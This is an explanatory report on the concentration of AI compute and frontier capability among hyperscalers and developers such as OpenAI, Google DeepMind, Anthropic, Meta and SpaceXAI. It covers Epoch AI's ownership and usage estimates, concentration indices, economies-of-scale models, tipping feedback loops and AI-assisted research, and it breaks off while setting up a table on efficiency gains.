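# Concentration of computing power and frontier capability among AI developers: causes, economic models and forecasts

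## Who owns AI compute and who uses it

AI systems learn and run on specialised chips, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 70% of the world's supply, measured by speed. These owners only partly overlap with the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta (through Meta Superintelligence Labs) and SpaceXAI, known as xAI until the rocket company SpaceX bought it. Economists, regulators and AI researchers are interested in both groups because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI capability, and a company that controls a scarce input can affect who competes and on what terms. Some attribute the concentration to the cost of working at scale, others to the power of chip and cloud suppliers or to governments' trade rules, and they disagree about whether it will last. All of these arguments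 depend on chip counts, which no company publishes in full.

"Compute" means the capacity of AI chips to perform calculations, whether used for research, for training a model or for inference, which is running a finished model for its users. A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose models at or near the best measured capability. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI development. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns compute, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published five months later, covers who uses it. Nearly all the figures are estimates, some much firmer than others.

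### Counting chips, owners and users

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Simply counting chips would mislead, because the newest perform several times as many operations per second as those of a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e and one Amazon Trainium2 about 0.66.

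The H100e unit leaves out memory, the speed of connections between chips and the quality of the software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. It can be much less accurate for inference, so two fleets with the same H100e count may serve quite different numbers of customers. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a new measure of the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. By that measure, world capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

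One company can own AI chips that another uses. At Stargate Abilene, a data-centre campus in Texas, the developers Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the compute, and OpenAI uses it but has no known stake in the site. The chips are counted as Oracle's in a list of owners and as OpenAI's in a list of users, so adding the two lists would count them twice.

Renting connects the companies that own AI compute with those that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs receive allotments from parent companies that own far more than they give the laboratories. Meta also rents from other cloud companies. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. Since May 2026, SpaceX has both owned the compute behind one frontier developer and rented compute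 to another. A company that rents compute can decide what to train on it during the lease, but the owner decides who gets the capacity afterward.

Epoch AI attributes ownership of data centres without strict legal or financial criteria, according to its *FAQ*. For example, it credits all of the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis to SpaceX, although SpaceX owns it jointly with outside investors.

### From chip sales to owners

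Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts with the chip sellers. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from that revenue, estimated average prices and Nvidia's remarks on volumes.

Dividing those chips among buyers is harder, because Nvidia does not name them. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half splits. Epoch AI reconciles these figures and estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7 to 8%. It then compares these shares with each company's capital expenditure (capex), its spending on long-lived assets such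 as chips and buildings. Epoch AI raised Meta's share as a result of this comparison. Analysts had put it at 11% in 2024, and if it had stayed there in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen, which Epoch AI found implausible during an AI building boom.

Bulk discounts require a small correction. Suppose hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else. The average price is (1 − *hd*) times the full price, and a hyperscaler pays (1 − *d*) times the full price, so it gets (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10%, this factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

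Other makes of chip are easier to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns Google all of its own TPUs up to the end of 2025, Amazon its Trainium chips, and Chinese customers as a group Huawei's chips. It assigns most of AMD's chips to Meta and Microsoft, based largely on a single estimate by Omdia. It uses data centre capacity instead of sales to estimate the holdings of SpaceXAI and of CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI-only cloud companies, or "neoclouds". Epoch AI runs the whole calculation thousands of times with different values for each uncertain input, and reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

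Those ranges cover only the uncertainties the researchers modelled, and past revisions better show how wrong a figure can be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales reports that the institute cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million once it could use volumes that Amazon had disclosed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip owners reports that the institute had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by around a million H100e, or 5%. The estimates also rely on analysts' splits that mostly date from 2024 and early 2025, and Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips are used. The main ownership totals leave out chips smuggled into China.

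With those cautions, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version of this finding, still in circulation, gave about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The double count of Oracle's chips probably accounts for most of the difference. Removing a million H100e from a total of 21 million, with the hyperscalers' holdings unchanged, raises their share from about 68% to 71%. In both versions, the rise over two years is larger than the correction.

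Google is well ahead of the other four, with around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes roughly three-quarters of Google's compute to TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. The other hyperscalers had bought most of their compute from Nvidia. Google's position therefore depends much more on its own chips than on buying more Nvidia chips than the others. In Nvidia compute, Epoch AI ranks Google level with Amazon and behind Microsoft and Meta.

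Outside the five, CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e, counting chips that did not yet have power, and SpaceXAI's two Memphis data centres had about 550,000. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the total. The rest is spread across dozens of smaller clouds, nationally backed projects outside the United States, research laboratories and firms such as Tesla. Nobody has published a full breakdown.

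### From electrical power to users

Sales figures don't show who uses rented chips, so the researchers estimate OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power from their electricity capacity. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's stated power capacity into a number of chips. Data centres use power for cooling as well as computing, and the researchers give 90% odds that OpenAI's figure covers only the computing equipment. They assume that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained Nvidia's chip generations in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, after an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters. They then divide by the watts each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. In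 their example, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s at 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60% of the power these chips need, so OpenAI gets 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s, or 40,000 of each. With the real figures, the method gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its spending. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at going rental prices would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. This agrees with the estimate based on power, which supports both, but the match is weaker for 2024, when the spending estimate is 506,000 and the power estimate is 384,000. The largest risk of error is in what OpenAI meant by "gigawatt". If it quoted the power of whole facilities, its true total would be just over a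 million H100e.

The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors about a competitor. Epoch AI widens the range to allow for this source, then assumes that about half the power went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The result is 1.19 million H100e. This estimate does not fit well with reported spending. Anthropic's reported compute bill of $6.8 billion was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity in the memo is nearly 75% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a fleet that grew mostly late in the year could explain the difference, as could an error in the memo. Project Rainier, the Amazon programme that builds data centres for Anthropic, provides some independent support for the estimate. Two of its campuses probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e by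 the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs.

For SpaceXAI, the researchers count the chips in the company's own data centres, which SpaceX has described in some detail, and add a little for rented capacity. For DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, they have to guess how each parent company divides its chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five |
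|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

Epoch AI published the medians and intervals when it launched its users data, and the shares are calculated from those figures. The accompanying documentation lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI instead of 615,000, a difference too small to affect anything below.

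"In use" means available to the developer and switched on, so a rented chip that sits idle overnight still counts. The totals depend more on how Epoch AI treats models sold through another company's cloud. It includes the compute used to run Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's platform, because Anthropic pays for it. It leaves out the compute used to run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's platform in 2025, because Microsoft supplied it and passed a fifth of the revenue to OpenAI. Including that compute might add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total and turn its narrow lead over DeepMind into a comfortable one. There is a fair case for leaving it out, since OpenAI could not have moved those chips to research.

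No later figures cover all five developers. As of its November 25, 2026 update, Epoch AI's dataset page, *Leading AI companies*, still dated the users data to September 9. Some later developments suggest that the ranking has changed since the table's date. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Its compute and infrastructure costs were nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's laboratory, also grew, because SpaceX built compute faster than it leased it out. The laboratory had around 1.1 million H100e by the middle of 2026. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, so it should join the list of chip owners for 2026.

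### Why Google's fleet does not settle DeepMind's rank

Google owned almost three times as many H100e as OpenAI used, yet DeepMind may have had less compute available than OpenAI. Epoch AI puts Google's owned fleet at 4.98 million H100e and estimates that 69% of it, or 3.42 million, was operating at the end of 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic, as well as chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half supports DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with advertising, search, maps and many other services.

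DeepMind's portion of the whole is therefore an average of two unknowns:

DeepMind's share = (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud) + (internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use)

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half. The average, 46% of 3.42 million, gives the 1.58 million in the table. A 51% share would match OpenAI's median. Epoch AI's range for the share is 32% to 67%, so we can't tell from public evidence which of the two has more compute.

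Some evidence suggests that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's compute. Alphabet reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, which is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google probably also gets more computing per dollar, because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement about Cloud, which leaves half of the compute for internal use. With the compute needed to run Gemini for consumers included, DeepMind could use that entire half, leaving nothing for advertising or search. DeepMind's share may also be lower because Google has many other profitable uses for its chips. Its advertising business is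 about as large as Meta's, which uses a great deal of compute.

The ranking of developers may also depend on whether one compares total compute or only the compute used for research and training. OpenAI used about half of its compute, some 900,000 H100e, for research and training, and the rest to serve around a billion users. Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI for research and training, even if its total was smaller. Research and training compute may be the better measure for forecasting who will build the next strong model, but estimates of it are even less certain than estimates of the totals.

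Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. A large part of those chips ran recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, and outside analysts put the split between recommenders and frontier AI near half and half. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at 52%, with a range from 33% to about 80%, and adds some 90,000 H100e for rented capacity. This uncertainty does not change which laboratory ranks first, because Meta's would only just have matched OpenAI even if it had used every running chip the company owned.

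### One set of figures, several degrees of concentration

Economists often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from close to zero, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 100² = 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and four small firms scores higher than one with five firms of equal size.

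Among the five developers in the table, the squared shares are 809 for OpenAI, 668 for DeepMind, 377 for Anthropic, 264 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 101 for SpaceXAI, which add up to an index of about 2,220. The lowest possible index for five firms is 2,000, when each has a 20% share, so compute was spread fairly evenly among these five. The index is the same as it would be for 4.5 equal-sized firms (10,000 divided by 2,220).

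The result hardly depends on the weakest estimates. If DeepMind's true figure were at the bottom of its interval and the other four stayed at their medians, the index would be about 2,220, because OpenAI's larger share would offset DeepMind's smaller one. If DeepMind's figure were at the top, the index would be about 2,450. Measurement error of this kind can change which company ranks first, but several rivals would still appear close together.

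The choice of the five developers matters far more. Epoch AI began with American companies and picked the developers with the most compute, so the list leaves out the Chinese laboratories as well as Microsoft's and Amazon's own model-building teams. It also leaves out everyone who uses AI chips for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating, assuming installation takes one quarter. The five developers' 6.1 million is 38% of the operating total. Much of the rest probably went to recommender systems, smaller developers, people running open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and work on images, sound, biology and robots.

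If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were operating, and the same 6.1 million would be slightly more than half of that. But a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. With both fleets at the low end of their operating range, the total for the five would be roughly 5.6 million, or 47%, which is still slightly under half.

The five developers with the most compute contribute only about 325 points to the index when their shares are measured against all 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. The other users are mostly unknown, but if none of them had more than a million H100e, the total could not exceed about 710. Ownership is more concentrated. Google owned 25% and the other four hyperscalers owned 46% between them, so the index for owners must be at least 1,150. The world's AI chips therefore had relatively few owners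 and a great many users, and the top five developers had fairly similar amounts of compute.

The comparison among the five developers is the natural one for judging whether one of them will outspend its rivals. For a newcomer looking for chips, the total stock and the small number of companies that own it also matter. The 62% outside the five is not all freely available, because much of it is committed under long contracts and Google and Meta use some of it for profitable recommender systems. Some capacity does change hands. The table lists the chips in Colossus 1 under SpaceXAI, but Anthropic was renting them five months after the table's date.

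## The case that economies of scale will leave few frontier developers

The top five developers have fairly similar amounts of compute, but some economists expect their number to shrink even if everyone competes fairly, because frontier models are very expensive to build, developers must pay that cost before they have any sales, and the cost keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Concentrating Intelligence*, along with considerable evidence against it.

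### A large bill before the first customer

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training, which produces the general model, costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. They cite an Epoch AI estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular application, adds a much smaller fixed cost per application. Only the cost of running the model rises with the number of customers. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) written by its GPT-4o model, a price thought to be near its own cost. The same training bill is therefore a tenth as large a share of revenue for a developer that earns ten times as much as its rival.

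Economies of scope add to this advantage. The same model can find errors in computer code, plan a holiday and answer questions about health, so a developer that has paid for one use has paid for most of the others. A firm that serves a single industry has to fund a model of the same general quality from that industry's revenue alone.

The fixed cost of developing a frontier model is well above the price of its final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. According to the figures Korinek and Vipra use, spending on compute for frontier training runs has also roughly tripled each year for 15 years.

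The claim that serving customers is cheap has held up less well. OpenAI now uses about half of its compute to serve users, and the amount grows with usage. AI developers have large economies of scale compared with most industries, but they cannot copy their product for free as a software company can.

The need for skilled researchers and data makes entry harder still. Researchers like to work where there is enough compute to try their ideas, and they gain from working beside one another, so newcomers usually have to hire from the leaders and pay a premium. Training new researchers takes years. Developers have already used much of the good public text, and many publishers now block the crawlers that collect it, a restriction the first developers did not face. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Developers can replace some of the missing text with text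 that models generate, but generating it takes compute, which is also hard for newcomers to get.

Korinek and Vipra therefore conclude that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer frontier developers. They think this realisation helped bring about the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google absorbed much of three smaller AI firms, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. But the market grows as better models attract more spending, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

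### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and later work, the economist John Sutton worked out when a market can grow without making room for new firms. A sunk cost is money a firm cannot get back. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) defines the sunk cost of entry as what a firm pays to enter a market minus what it recovers by leaving.

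In some industries, technology sets this cost. Every entrant needs a plant of about the same size, so when the market doubles, it can support more plants. In others, firms choose the cost themselves, because spending on research or advertising makes the product more attractive without making each unit much more expensive to produce. Sutton called these costs endogenous. When such a market grows, the same improvement in quality brings in more revenue, so every firm has reason to spend more on quality. Existing firms put the new revenue into bigger budgets, and concentration stays above some minimum however large the market becomes.

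A small invented example shows the mechanism. Developers compete for a pool of profit, Π, counted before the cost of building models. Each chooses how much to spend, *x*, and receives a share of the pool proportional to *x* raised to the power *a*. Let *a* be 1.25, so that a developer that outspends a rival by 1% earns about 1.25% more than that rival. Each developer raises its spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. For a developer with share *s*, that happens at

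*x* = *a* × Π × *s* × (1 − *s*)

The developer receives Π × *s*, so it covers its spending only if *a* × (1 − *s*) is at most 1. With *N* equal developers, *s* is 1/*N*, and the condition becomes *N* ≤ *a*/(*a* − 1). This limit does not depend on the size of the pool. For *a* = 1.25, it is five firms.

| Profit pool | Developers | Each receives | Each spends | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 5 | $12.0 billion | $12.0 billion | 0 |
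| $60 billion | 6 | $10.0 billion | $10.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| $120 billion | 5 | $24.0 billion | $24.0 billion | 0 |
| $120 billion | 6 | $20.0 billion | $20.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |

When the pool doubles, the five developers double their spending, and a sixth developer still loses money. If a frontier model cost $12 billion whatever the size of the market, the larger pool would support ten developers.

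The limit depends heavily on *a*. When *a* is 1.5, at most three developers can survive, and when it is 1.1, at most eleven can. At 1 or below, this mechanism sets no limit, and the number of firms grows with the market until ordinary set-up costs stop it. The argument for a small number of survivors therefore depends on how strongly customers reward the quality that extra spending buys.

Sutton also showed that the effect is weaker when groups of customers need different technologies. A firm that outspends its rivals in one group then gains little in the others, so many specialists can coexist. Economies of scope matter so much here because improvements to a general-purpose model carry over to nearly every group at once, making the reward for outspending rivals larger than it would be in an industry of separate niches.

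### Price wars and quick entry

The market still looked competitive when Korinek and Vipra studied it. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a single leading model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Their October 2024 version counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, and by November the count was 16. On a popular leaderboard where users compare two answers with little other information, OpenAI's best model would beat Google's best only about 55% of the time, and fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58%.

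The count of 16 is weaker evidence against the scale argument than it looks, because GPT-4 is a fixed standard. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a fixed standard by about two-thirds a year, so many firms can pass last year's frontier though few can afford to reach this year's. The close scores at the top are harder to explain by economies of scale, since those four developers were all building at the frontier at the time.

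Prices were also low. Korinek and Vipra report that the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models, a situation close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price equals the cost of one more unit. Such prices benefit customers but leave nothing to pay for training. In Sutton's theory, harder price competition leads to fewer firms because each needs a larger share of the market to recover its sunk costs. The digital platforms of the early 2000s went through years of entry and losses before a shake-out left one or a few in each market. Price wars among AI developers could end the same way, or continue as long as investors fund the losses.

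xAI, now SpaceXAI, had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how "contestable" the market is for anyone willing to spend enough. In strict theory, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains, a contestable market has no sunk costs. A newcomer can enter, undercut the incumbents and leave without losing its investment, and the threat of this keeps profits at zero. The cost of training a frontier model, however, is mostly sunk, because an outdated model is worth little. Spending on chips is easier to recover. SpaceX has been able to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and an entrant that expects to find a tenant for its data centre risks much less than the full cost. The chance of finding one depends on compute remaining scarce.

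### When a lead in compute grows

The market could also tip, with one firm's advantage reinforcing itself until no rival can catch up. Korinek and Vipra think AI models lack one of the main causes of tipping in digital platforms, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But habit could still keep users with the leading firm. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google had 7%.

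*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how compute could cause tipping. More compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for the next round of compute. This loop does not necessarily enlarge a lead. Suppose one developer has 10% more compute than an otherwise identical rival. Its lead grows if the resulting model earns enough to give it a 15% advantage in the next round, but shrinks if the model earns enough for only a 5% advantage, even though both companies are growing.

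Economists describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of the steps:

loop strength = capability's response to compute × revenue's response to capability × compute's response to revenue

A lead grows if the product of the elasticities is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues analyse this kind of loop for a whole economy and note that it applies equally to a single firm's revenue. They assume that compute grows in proportion to revenue, which sets the last elasticity at 1.

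Their figures allow a rough estimate of the other two. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and estimate that 10% more training compute adds about 0.6 points. For a 10% lead in compute to pay for itself, each point would have to raise revenue by around 15%. Each year, training compute has grown four- to fivefold and algorithms have become about three times as efficient, which together imply a gain of about 17 points. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which works out to 6 to 7% per point. A 10% lead in compute would therefore raise revenue by about 4%, giving a loop strength of roughly 0.4.

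This estimate could be too high or too low. It attributes all the growth in revenue to better models, even though some customers would have come anyway as AI became familiar. But it also assumes that all developers improve together. A developer that pulls ahead alone also takes customers from its rivals, so its revenue could respond much more strongly when models are close substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that most of the laboratories' budgets come from investors acting on their expectations, rather than from current revenue. This funding strengthens the loop if it goes mainly to the leader and weakens it if it goes to a challenger. Google and Meta can also fund their laboratories from advertising, so they may not have to cut compute after a poor year for their models.

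### A simulation of data feedback

Usage brings in data as well as money. Conversations, corrections and accepted code changes can help a developer train its next model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates a market in which this feedback could tip competition toward one firm.

Zhang and Zhang's simulation covers 20 years and includes four AI developers and 50 firms that build products on the developers' models. Customers prefer better models but don't all choose the best one. Each developer collects data in proportion to its usage, and the data gradually become outdated. One developer starts with 10% more data than the others. Zhang and Zhang vary the "flywheel intensity" from 0.5 to 2.5. This is the rate at which usage becomes useful training data, divided by the rate at which those data lose their value.

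Below an intensity of about 1.5, the head start fades and the four developers end up with equal shares, an HHI of 2,500. Above it, the leader takes nearly the whole market and the HHI approaches 10,000. Zhang and Zhang use a baseline intensity of 1.2, so shares converge. However, they list that value as one they set below the tipping threshold, and they don't measure the real ratio.

They also give a formula for when a lead grows:

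(η*Q* / μ*D*) × θ(1 − 1/*N*) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

The first factor compares the inflow of new data (η times usage *Q*) with the loss of old data (μ times the stock *D*). The second is how much market share responds to quality among *N* developers, and the third is how much quality responds to data. On the right, δ₂ represents the forces that pull the market back toward equality.

The formula is hard to reconcile with the simulation. When a developer's stock of data is steady, inflow equals loss and the first factor is 1, whatever the flywheel intensity. The baseline values make the second factor about 1.9 and the third about 0.85, for a product of 1.6, while δ₂ is 0.6. With these values, the formula implies that the market should tip, but the simulated shares converge. Elsewhere in the paper, δ₂ is the extra rate at which a lagging developer's model loses value, which would widen gaps instead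 of closing them. Another parameter, the sensitivity to progress at the frontier, is 2.8 in the list of assumptions but 1.5 in the calculation that checks the results. A threshold is plausible, since it follows from any feedback loop working against a steady loss, but the threshold figure of 1.5 deserves little weight.

Data feedback may also be fairly weak for AI models. Korinek and Vipra say user data are not the main source of improvements in quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data feedback can even favour the firm that is behind, if each additional batch of data improves a model less than the last. In another of Zhang and Zhang's experiments, one developer permanently raised its research spending by half and took almost the entire market within five years. A lasting advantage in spending therefore hurt rivals far more in their simulated market than a head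 start in data did.

### When AI does the research

Korinek and Vipra identify another source of increasing returns that older digital platforms lacked. A laboratory with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader could keep pulling further ahead, and in the extreme case a model that improves itself without human help could give its owner a monopoly. When they wrote, the main sign of this feedback effect was Google's statement that AI produced over a quarter of its new code.

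In 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how employees went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that account, reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the company's coding agent, and that code output per person had risen eightfold.

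Both companies went further in September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on. A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were benefiting from a model that its competitors could not yet use. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make that assessment.

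These figures mostly measure how much AI the laboratories use, but a compounding lead depends on how much that use speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues break this feedback into three elasticities. The first is the return to research, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. The second is the response of research effort to better AI, and the third is the response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale. For progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips, the product of the three must be greater than 1. One additional ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

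They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which makes the loop's strength about 0.6. At that strength, AI is helping to build AI, but progress would slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They add that the gain per point seems to be rising.

The verdict is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and one has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the required gain falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean that each unit of effort yields less and the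 required gain is higher. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

The same threshold applies to a race between two developers, although Cunningham and colleagues do not model one. Suppose two developers have the same staff and chips, and one is ahead. Above the threshold, better algorithms bring faster growth, so the leader's proportional advantage widens, whereas below it the advantage narrows. If their resources stay constant, the follower retraces the leader's path and remains the same number of months behind in both cases. But a six-month lag could leave the follower with a slightly worse model if progress is slowing, and a badly outdated one if it is accelerating.

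Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research and revenue loops add together, so the two combined can reach the threshold even if the research loop alone does not. The rough figures used here, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to about 1, not counting revenue spent on experiments or data. Both figures are too uncertain for us to tell from them which side of the threshold the leading developers are on. The revenue loop also takes longer, since money must first be turned into working data centres.

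An acceleration could also stop early. If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the remaining parts soon determine the pace. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these already achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, automated research can at most double it. Some observers think that research agents make only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) therefore compares an agent to a robot that picks low-hanging apples. The first laboratory with such an agent would get a burst of progress, but its rivals could make the same easy improvements once they had agents of their own.

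A METR experiment reported by The Decoder offers some support for this picture. Six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which human contributors had already made 33 times faster. Each could spend up to $10,000, but they achieved only small gains. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each additional 1% of speed. However, most of the easy improvements had been made before the models started, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted stronger models.

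Compute may be the tightest limit on research. If a laboratory's automated researchers propose more experiments than its chips can run, further proposals add little, and the advantage would pass from the developer with the most capable model to the one with the most compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far researchers and experimental compute can substitute for each other was inconclusive. Their calculations also follow one developer at a time, so they omit what rivals might learn by imitating its models or building on open-weight ones.

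## The case that the frontier will stay crowded

Matching a level of capability that another developer has already reached costs much less than getting there first, and the cost keeps falling. Rivals learn the leaders' methods from papers, departing employees and the models themselves. A leader's sales also help challengers raise money by showing investors that the product works. If this continues, rising costs at the frontier won't drive developers out as long as customers will pay for models that are a few months behind the best.

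In spring 2026 several developers had models with similar capabilities. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159 on the ECI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, each with a margin of error of several points. The four-point spread equals about three months of progress at the rate of about 17 points a year calculated earlier. The Chinese developer Moonshot had reached 152 with its open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

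### Who gains from cheaper training

Falling costs help followers catch up, but they also help the leader move on. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these two effects. They write the performance *p* of a model as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve the first function and better algorithms improve the second. Together they can cut costs very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

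The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which benefits everyone, including the leader. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual. The large investor gets a new capability first, then the firm, then the individual, and by then the large investor has gone well beyond it.

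Suppose that each year a leader spends $1 billion on a model, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency triples. The table shows what each year's models would have cost to train in year 0.

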